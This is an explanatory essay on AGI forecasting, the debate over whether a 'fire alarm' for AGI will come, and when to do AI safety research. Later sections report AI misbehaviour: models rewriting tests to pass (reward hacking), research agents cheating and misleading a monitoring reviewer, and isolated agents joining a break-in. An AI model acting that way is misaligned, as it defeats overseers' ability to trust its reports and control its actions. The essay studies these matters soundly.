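Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, draws on both readings. In a 2026 essay she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", a concept that was useful while it was still far off. If AI had improved evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it might have met all the different definitions at about the same time. Instead its abilities are uneven, and today's systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. She thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier programs weren't.

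Toner suggests that people who expect a great change should name the milestone they think will cause it. Those who fear an intelligence explosion should talk about fully automated AI research, and those who fear permanent mass unemployment should talk about AI as adaptable as people. AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips would no longer need humans and could dispense with them. If AI became conscious, people would have to rethink how they treat it.

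Naming specific milestones would clear up much confusion, because someone who says "AGI in 2028" would have to say what she expects to happen. But some milestones would be no easier to recognise than AGI. A laboratory could count the research tasks that its staff still do, though outsiders would have to trust the count. Consciousness would raise Feser's problem in its hardest form, since a convincing imitation might behave exactly like a conscious system.

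Toner also mentions milestones that nobody could miss, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. These are vivid and stop people from seeming to agree while imagining different things, but they would come far too late to serve as a warning.

### A contract that needed an answer

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a practical way to settle whether AGI had arrived, because money depended on it. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but the agreement excluded AGI and left OpenAI's board to decide when it had been reached. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

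In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. A panel could have corrected for the companies' self-interest, but its members would still have had to choose among the definitions of AGI, with billions of dollars depending on their choice.

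Huxiu reports that the companies later replaced the trigger with fixed terms. They may have had other, commercial reasons, since investors and lenders prefer payments that end on a known date. Still, two of the best-informed companies in the field had a strong incentive to find a workable test and chose fixed dates instead.

At the launch of Astra, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission, even a spiritual one. Separating the term from the agreement removed one reason to suspect his motives, but it also meant that no panel had to check whether he was right.

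## Do people need an agreed alarm before they act?

An engineer who is privately convinced that AGI is close may still do nothing if nobody around her seems worried. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay takes its title and main argument from this problem. He based the argument on an experiment in which students sat in a room filling with smoke.

### Three students and a vent

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later, according to CNM's psychology textbook, they began releasing white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. If nobody reported the smoke, they ended the experiment after six minutes. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and some sat with two other students who also didn't know the smoke was staged.

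| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student and two calm actors | 10% |
| Three students | 38% |

*The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the psychologists' description of the nine students out of ten who stayed with the actors. They coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept filling in their questionnaires. Staying was less foolish than it sounds, because the calm of two other people is some evidence that smoke is harmless.

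The groups of three are harder to excuse, since nobody in them had any reason to be calm. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance that at least one of the three would do so was

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, and just one of the 24 students spoke up in the first four minutes.

The students who stayed said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a truth gas that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

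One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think because they are all hiding the same doubt. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees two calm faces, and concludes there is nothing to worry about. All three know about the smoke, but none knows that the others are worried. They lack common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

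### Does the result hold up?

Published replications of the smoke experiment itself are hard to find. The psychologist Dominic Abrams repeated it on film but never wrote up the results. He told Katja Grace (2021), the AI Impacts researcher behind the expert surveys, that people had always been slower to react when other people were present.

The broader finding, that the presence of other people makes an individual less likely to help in an emergency, has much more support. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed research from the 1960s to 2010 and described many studies that found this effect.

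The effect of having other people around depends on how obvious the danger is. The Psychologist reports an experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of the participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. If this holds for AI, other people's calm should matter much more while the signs are ambiguous than once the danger is plain.

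Crowds can also be safer than the laboratory results suggest. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was most likely where the most people were present. Each individual may still be reluctant. If twenty people decide independently, each needs only an 11% chance of stepping in for there to be a 90% chance that somebody does. The smoke experiment is unusual because adding people made it less likely that anyone would act.

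Besides being embarrassed, people probably also hold back because they assume that somebody else will intervene. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, explains that Latané and Darley blamed this diffusion of responsibility too. In another of their experiments, participants heard a person apparently having a seizure in another room. Those who thought four other people could also hear it were less likely to help, and much slower, even though none of those people could see what the participant did. Making everyone certain of the danger wouldn't solve this, because they could all still leave it to someone else.

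### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Yudkowsky thought that fire alarms get people to leave a building mainly by creating common knowledge, rather than by telling them there is a fire. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He considered an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he couldn't remember ever hearing one that had turned out to mean a real fire.

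Yudkowsky claimed that people would always be able to dispute the signs that AGI was near, not that there would be no signs. A sceptic can always reply, as with Deep Blue, that the task was easier than it looked. Some leading researchers had said they would be persuaded by evidence such as seeing how to build AGI with their current tools, but Yudkowsky thought they would get that evidence only when AGI was almost finished. He therefore expected no moment when everyone would agree that AGI was close and that it was respectable to act.

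Yudkowsky offered a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but doesn't think that is enough to justify a precaution. She should imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same odds and agrees that the precaution is right. If she would then take it, he said, uncertainty about the date wasn't what had stopped her.

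This is a good way to notice embarrassment, but it proves less than he thought. If everyone else independently reached the same odds, she would have reason to trust her own estimate more. Some precautions also work only if other people take them too. A company that won't slow down alone might sensibly agree to slow down with all its rivals.

Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about how governments would respond to a clear sign. He argued that a government competent enough to respond well to a warning would already be doing most of the right things, and that one that had ignored the problem for years would probably respond badly to the next warning too.

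### People who ignore the bell

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of alarms. In Abrams' film, an alarm also rings, but the participant sitting among actors stays in the room. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then moved quickly when a fire warden arrived. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals, though she isn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation.

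These failures are a problem for the theory that alarms create common knowledge. If people sometimes stay put when an alarm rings, someone who hears one can't be sure that others will think it reasonable to leave.

Grace thinks fire alarms help mostly in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and alert people at the other end of the building to a fire they can't see. Authorities may also enforce them, so a student who stays in her dormitory may have to argue with the university police. The noise alone is a good reason to go outside. Even the social effect of an alarm can be partial, as when it gives a cautious person a reason she can cite for looking around for a fire, so she doesn't have to rely on her own sense of smell.

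Most of these mechanisms don't need a single decisive moment. In Grace's experience, one person in a group asks casually whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. At each step they learn a little about the danger and about how worried the others are. She expects societies to respond to AI similarly, through accumulating evidence, discussion, and a few people who speak up early and accept the embarrassment. The fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

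She isn't sure that fear is the right explanation either. She would find it just as hard to walk out of a quiet room because hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, and nobody would call that cowardice. People seem reluctant to do almost anything conspicuous. She calls someone in this condition "groupstruck". Groups may also be right to be calmer than individuals, who may panic about things that a second opinion would settle.

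### Dangers that people noticed in time

Grace tested her view against six real risks. The ozone layer is probably the best case for her view. A few scientists suspected that chemicals in spray cans were destroying the layer, and in 1976 the United States National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported them. Several countries then banned the chemicals from sprays, years before anyone discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985. The report was something like an alarm, but it was written only because some people were already worried enough to investigate.

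Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is another example. A few biologists' worries about certain experiments led to a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on safety rules despite opposition from some colleagues. But only about 140 scientists attended, and they included many of the people who could do the experiments, so agreement was much easier to reach than it would be among competing companies and governments.

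Her other cases are less encouraging. Concern about climate change has grown for decades without any single alarm, and the issue now divides people along political lines. Concern about Covid rose and fell in waves, with no general agreement about how careful to be. Hiroshima was a very clear signal, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. In AI, her survey had found that the median machine learning expert gave about a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, even though nothing like an alarm had sounded.

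These examples show that people often worry without an alarm, but they are weaker evidence that people act in time. Grace chose risks that eventually became famous, so the examples leave out any that a group ignored until it was too late. Early warnings also don't always lead to action. Engineers warned about the space shuttle Challenger's seals the night before it broke apart in 1986, and their managers launched it anyway.

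### Making it easier to speak

Grace suggests sixteen remedies. The simplest is for someone to voice a concern first, so that the next person risks much less embarrassment. Others can help by reacting to strange-sounding worries with curiosity instead of laughter. People also speak more freely in small groups, so an organiser who expects silence in a full hall could let everyone discuss the question in pairs beforehand.

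Several of Grace's remedies move the decision away from the moment when acting could make someone seem fearful. If a university official writes an evacuation policy before an emergency, neither the official nor the students who later follow it look frightened. An AI company could appoint someone with the authority to halt a project, as a fire warden has the authority to clear a building. Individuals can state in advance what would change their behaviour, so that they notice if their standards slip. Grace adds that people who think alarms matter should build one, since fire alarms don't occur naturally either.

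She also recommends evidence that people can cite, such as surveys of experts. In Geiger (2025), a study of climate opinion in 11 countries, people underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling them the true figure had almost no effect, apart from making them slightly more willing to speak. This suggests that publishing a survey is a weak substitute for an alarm. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, though, because each participant learned what others believed but not that the others now knew it too.

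### Where the two accounts meet

A model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 helps show how both accounts could be right. Suppose ten people in an office smell smoke. One will leave whatever the others do. The second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on up to the tenth. The first person walks out, the second follows, and soon everyone has left without needing an alarm.

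If the second person instead waits for two people to leave, the first person goes but nobody follows. Nine people stay in the smoke, though they are almost exactly as worried as in the earlier example. An alarm would have made them all leave at once, but when each person waits for others to go first, one person's extra hesitation can keep the rest from leaving.

Yudkowsky and Grace agree that people understate their worries in front of others and should correct for that tendency, and that no technical advance is likely to settle the argument about AGI. But Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain until AGI was very close, so he saw no point in waiting for more certainty. Grace thinks that the evidence and the conversation will keep changing, and that the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act. In her view, someone who has looked at the evidence, allowed for the fear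 of embarrassment and still thinks the danger is small should keep watching.

### What happened after ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

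Public alarm about AI started with a real advance in the technology, and heads of the leading laboratories were soon talking about extinction. This was better than Yudkowsky had predicted. He had expected any general panic to start with something like a Hollywood film and to concern relatively trivial dangers. Grace came closer in 2021, when she wrote that a warning from someone like Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because a respected person was taking responsibility for the judgement. Many respected people took that responsibility when they signed the statement of May 2023.

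But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about the signs. They disagreed about whether ChatGPT was a step towards AGI, and no leading laboratory took the six-month pause. Concern can also fade. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. The response to AI so far seems more like the response to Covid than like an office that steadily empties.

### The agreement of September 2026

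In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", so a worried engineer could see that many of her colleagues were worried too. On 12 September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

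Three rival developers had now publicly accepted that AI was moving too fast, which is about as close to common knowledge as an industry is likely to get. Grace's account explains this more easily, because the concern built up over years and respected people made it safer for others to speak. Yudkowsky's account is also consistent with it, since he allowed that signs might become blatant shortly before the end. He will have been right about the timing if AGI turns out to have been very close in September 2026.

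The agreement produced less action than readers of either account might expect. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embarrassment can't explain this, because by then the heads of both companies had spoken. The smoke-filled room is a poor comparison here, since a student who leaves is safer whether or not the others follow, while a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Each company could prefer that everyone slow down and still have a reason to keep going, even when the danger is common knowledge. To slow down together, they would also need a way to check that the others were keeping their promises.

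Governments were divided as well. By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, writing that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with no legal force. It called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. On the day of the signing, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

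Yudkowsky could cite this as an example of a government responding badly to a warning it had not prepared for. Grace could answer that within about two weeks the president had moved from rejecting guardrails to signing a weak version of them. She had also noticed that people's worries often become signs of which political side they are on. Expressing a fear may then win someone friends on their own side, but it makes agreement with the other side harder.

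### Was it nearness or damage?

People may have been reacting to July's break-in at Hugging Face rather than to the approach of general capability. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part in the break-in. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived, by contrast, mostly started an argument about what the term means.

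Amodei's essay does point to how near AI is to a threshold, though a narrower one than AGI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Nearness and the breach are also hard to separate as causes, because the same progress that brought AI closer to doing its own research had made the agents good at breaking into computers. A reasonable guess is that insiders were responding to both, and that politicians found the breach easier to act on.

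An incident has advantages as an alarm because it has a date and a victim, and people can see that something went wrong without defining general intelligence. It resembles the large, violent man in Fischer's experiment, who was so obviously dangerous that people helped almost as often in company as alone.

Incidents are a poor measure of how close an AI system is to general capability. A laboratory with a mediocre model and careless testing may have a serious breach, while another with a far more capable model and better security has none. People who wait for damage before acting would worry about the wrong laboratory. They might also relax at the wrong time, because a model that learned to hide its misbehaviour would cause fewer visible incidents as it became more dangerous.

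## When should safety research be done if the distance is unknown?

People have to decide when to start safety research even if nobody can tell how far away general capability is. For years, many people who built AI thought it was far too early to start. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known case for waiting in an interview that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) dates to February 2015.

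### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few centuries, and some might die of pollution there, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying of a risk so far off, "I don't know how to productively work on that".

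According to Fortune (2016), he said a year later that he had no objection to committees studying the question, as long as he wasn't on one. But in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng complained that fear of killer AI was already causing policymakers to misallocate resources, when job losses were a more pressing problem.

The comparison with Mars works if the danger is distant and people can see it coming. Anyone could count the colonists as they arrived on Mars, but nobody can count the steps left to AGI. Ng's own answer shows the difficulty, because he also hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data and said that nobody could predict when it would come. Language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text, began to improve rapidly within a few years.

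The economist Robin Hanson has a better argument for waiting, which doesn't depend on the danger being centuries away. He thinks people learn to control a technology mainly by using it. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says that people in 1500 could have done little to learn how to control the organisations and weapons of the 20th century. He concludes that someone who worries about AI should mostly save her resources until she can see what the systems look like. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that saved resources grow, so she will have more to spend later.

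Hanson allows for exceptions, such as when an early choice has unusual influence over what follows. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he accepts that early work would make sense if one AI might suddenly leap ahead of everything else. But he is puzzled by people who expect gradual progress and still think the work is urgent.

### Aliens in thirty years

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI to an alien civilisation that emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. In Time's retelling, humanity sends an automatic reply saying it is out of the office. Yudkowsky used a version of the comparison in his 2017 essay, writing that if astronomers saw a spaceship due in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day.

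This doesn't answer Ng, who denied that anyone knew the aliens were coming. It doesn't quite answer Hanson either, because people could know when the aliens would land and still have no idea what they would be like.

Yudkowsky's other demand is harder to avoid. He said that anyone who proposes to wait should have a schedule of what needs doing and how long before general AI arrives each task should start. Without one, he said, they are probably just procrastinating. He added that anyone who can't think of anything useful to do now should be alarmed and spend at least two hours looking for something.

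This kind of schedule is hard to follow when the arrival date is unknown. Military planners have a similar problem, and Sarma and colleagues point out that these planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### Which work gains from waiting?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that when to do safety research depends on the kind of work. The main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness, is that people see a danger less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that developers built another kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that such specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

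But some work is more useful if done early. The sooner people change direction, the less effort they waste on the wrong course. Training at the start of a career is useful for longer. People can also recruit others, who may then recruit more. Ord guessed that one early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord also considered research that has to happen in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. If each stage depends on the one before, a thousand extra people in the final year won't make up for a late start. He was less sure of this point than of the others, because the business examples he knew of suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough.

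He concluded that the following decade should go mostly to setting direction and building capacity, with most research on specific dangers left to the decades after that. This is close to the schedule Yudkowsky demanded. Ord's conclusion relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. His preparatory decade ended in 2024. If Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, the stage for research on specific dangers will have lasted about five years instead of decades.

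### Preparing for the unlikely early date

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of Ord's argument but thought it neglected the possibility that AI would arrive early. If AI takes fifty years, thousands of people will have time to work on its safety. If it takes ten, only the few people already in the field can help, so each can make more difference.

His model compares work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of research then adds ten times as much to a total of 100 years as it does to a total of 1,000. This gives:

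value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = P × N × R

P is how likely an early arrival is compared with a late one. N is how relevant today's work would be to early AI compared with late AI. R is how much total work the late problem will receive compared with the early one. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and took the medians:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

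They thought general capability was less than a quarter as likely to arrive early as late, but they still estimated that safety work aimed at an early arrival would be about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one.

A second model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that early work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work aimed at late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

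He recommended doing some of both, and giving early arrival more attention than it was getting. He thought people avoided working on early arrival partly because they didn't want to look silly. Someone who works for twenty years on a danger that has only a small chance of arriving in that time will probably seem afterwards to have wasted those years.

The model is more useful for showing what people need to estimate than for its answer. Combining the lowest individual estimates makes soon-focused work worth about a tenth as much as later-focused work, while combining the highest makes it worth about 150 times as much. Still, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system is October 2032, which now falls within Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period, which runs until 2035.

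### Five years of work and a 5% chance

A simpler calculation shows what a delay costs. Suppose that a piece of safety research takes five years, and that AGI has a constant hazard of 5% a year. The work is useful only if someone finishes it first. If she starts after a delay of d years, then:

chance of finishing in time = 0.95ᵈ⁺⁵

If she starts now, the chance that she finishes before AGI is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If she starts in ten years, it is 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46. If she waits for a sign that appears two years before AGI, the chance is zero even if the sign is perfectly reliable, because she will finish three years late.

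These numbers leave out nearsightedness. Suppose that work started now is worth only a fraction *a* of what the same work would be worth if it started d years later, because she doesn't yet know what kind of system she is preparing for. Starting now is better if

a × 0.95⁵ > 0.95ᵈ⁺⁵, which simplifies to a > 0.95ᵈ.

The five years cancel out, so for a fixed delay the length of the project doesn't affect the choice. With a ten-year delay, the break-even value is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If early work is worth 80% as much as later work, starting now is better, at 0.62 against 0.46 for waiting. If Ord's figure of a tenth is right, waiting is much better, at 0.46 against 0.08 for starting now.

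The break-even value depends on the annual chance of AGI:

| Chance of AGI each year | A two-year wait is better if early work is worth less than | A ten-year wait is better if early work is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% |

The first row roughly represents Ng's view in 2015. If AGI is about a thousand years away on average, it makes sense to wait ten years even if waiting improves the work by only slightly more than 1%. His conclusion was reasonable given that estimate, which his critics mostly disputed. If the chance of AGI arriving is 20% a year, work should start now even if it is only an eighth as valuable as the work that could be done in ten years.

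In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, Ord gives about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, or between 4 and 5% a year, which is higher than his earlier estimate. He uses this estimate to decide whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have much effect. The book has an 80% chance of being in time, so he thinks it keeps about 80% of its value. He now considers it a mistake to have ruled out another book because he thought there wasn't time. But he also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved, since by then only the crudest responses would be possible.

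The calculation favors waiting too much in one respect, because it treats the choice as final. Suppose there is a 50% chance that early work suits the eventual system. If someone starts now, and starts again in ten years if the early work turns out not to suit it, her overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.46, or about 0.62, compared with 0.46 if she waits.

The second attempt costs money that, Hanson would say, the funder could have invested instead. At a return of 5% a year, $100 would become $163 in ten years. But if each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, 63% more money is worth less than one doubling. In a field that has hardly begun, spending some of the money early could easily be worth several doublings.

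### What became of the early research

We can't determine the value of *a* from the record of safety research done before large language models, but that record contains clear examples on both sides.

Learning from human preferences is the best example of why safety research should start early. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short video clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. They were using the backflip to develop a way to train systems towards goals that people could recognise but not write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

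That took about five years, so anyone who waited for ChatGPT before starting would have been too late to help train it. But the example is ambiguous. Companies wanted models that followed instructions, so they might well have developed the method anyway, which is one of the ways Ord thought early work could be wasted. The method also helped make ChatGPT popular, and so probably sped up the race to build more capable systems. Because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, it can also teach a model to flatter.

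Other early work identified problems that later turned up in practice. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described reward hacking but didn't solve it. In reward hacking, a system exploits its score instead of doing what people want. The paper's example was an imaginary cleaning robot that might close its eyes so that it couldn't see any mess. Language models now do something similar when they alter the tests for a computer program instead of fixing the program.

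Work at Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been much less useful so far. In his 2017 essay, he referred doubters to MIRI's research agenda on how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, trust its successors and handle mathematical claims it can't yet prove. One result, from 2016, was an elegant method for assigning probabilities to such claims. Developers don't seem to use it to train language models, which learn to reason from text rather than from a written theory. In 2020 MIRI said a newer line of its research had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

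This is roughly what Hanson would have predicted. Yudkowsky could reply that the questions are still open and may matter for later systems. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who needed answers by 2026.

Research on the inner workings of neural networks falls between these cases. Before 2020, Olah and others studied networks that recognise images and found small groups of connected units that detected curves or dog heads. Making a language model safe doesn't require these detectors, but researchers used the same approach on language models despite their different design, looking for meaningful features and tracing how they connect.

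Early safety research seems to have held up better when people could test it on a system that learned, even a toy one. This supports Hanson's preference for working with concrete systems, though a suitable one existed five years before ChatGPT. The sample is small, and successes are easy to pick out in hindsight. In 2017, a donor could reasonably have chosen to fund either the backflip experiment or the theory of ideal reasoning.

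Building a field avoids some of this risk, because researchers can move to new problems more easily than a finished theory can be adapted to them. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, around 2016, he had no idea what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now employs hundreds of people, and governments ask them for advice.

### Letting AI do the research

A newer reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do safety research faster and more cheaply than people can. Work that takes a person five years today might then take a machine a few weeks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that help build their successors could also help safety research keep up.

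The most detailed test so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, flattery, revealing private information and reward hacking.

For each behaviour, several agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's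 general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours, closing 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For each behaviour, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every test in which another AI tried to provoke the behaviour over several turns of conversation.

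Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers couldn't test an idea and revise it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

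In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues gave the AI a human idea to start from, and in 30 others they let it choose its own direction. Both groups did about equally well, which makes it harder to argue that AI systems still need human direction.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could correct a stronger one, which is closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training, and it used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet was working directly to raise the reported score, and a model can do well on ten chosen behaviours while getting worse at others that nobody measured.

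### How late can the help come?

The agents did well on problems that people had already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research where it's hard to tell whether an answer is right. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. People had built the benchmarks, and 98% of the methods for reducing flattery were versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the agents closed 21% of the gap on flattery instead of 29%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, if people had spent the past decade waiting for AI to do the research, the agents would have had much less published work to draw on and no benchmarks to score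 their attempts.

The person who waits for a sign two years before AGI has five years of safety research left, so she would finish just in time if AI made that research 2.5 times as fast. But an AI that can do safety research can probably also help build more capable AI. If it speeds up both by that factor, AGI will arrive in less than ten months and she will still be late. For her to finish in time, the speedup in safety research must be at least 2.5 times the speedup in the rest of AI research.

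Companies could try to arrange this by giving safety a larger share of their computing power. Chen and colleagues suspect that the opposite would happen by default, because it is easier to get feedback on whether a model has become more capable. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and detecting them reliably may take many such runs. If experiments like these take up two of the five years, even an infinitely fast researcher would still need those two years.

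It is also unclear whether people can trust the AI doing the research. A second monitor examined the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts. They caught the cheating partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not.

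The case for leaving safety research to AI is strongest for finding fixes for failures that people can already measure. It is weak for finding new kinds of failure, building tests for them, and working out how to catch an AI researcher that cheats. People need to do much of that work before they hand the rest over to AI, and it can take years. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI each year, delaying this work by two years is worthwhile only if that makes it at least 11% more valuable.

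## Can precautions be tied to measured thresholds instead?

A company can plan precautions without estimating how far away AGI is. It can name specific dangerous abilities, test each new model for them, and promise in advance what it will do if a model has one. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls these promises if-then commitments. The company commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, its developer couldn't release it until safeguards stopped users from getting that help.

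People who disagree about AGI can still agree on a promise like this because, as an earlier Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) points out, signing one doesn't require believing the danger is near. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. Someone who expects the danger in fifty years gives up almost nothing by signing, which makes agreement easier but also makes a signature weak evidence of what a company will do once the promise becomes hard to keep.

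### How wide a margin?

A company that tests its models once a year could have a harmless model at one test and a dangerous one six months later. The early policies therefore limited the gap between tests. They measured it partly in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. OpenAI's 2023 draft policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, called for them at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Anthropic also added a safety margin by setting its warning level about sixfold below the level it considered dangerous.

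Suppose a model scores just below the warning level, so the company does nothing until the next test. The time it then has to build safeguards is:

time left = time to grow sixfold − time between tests
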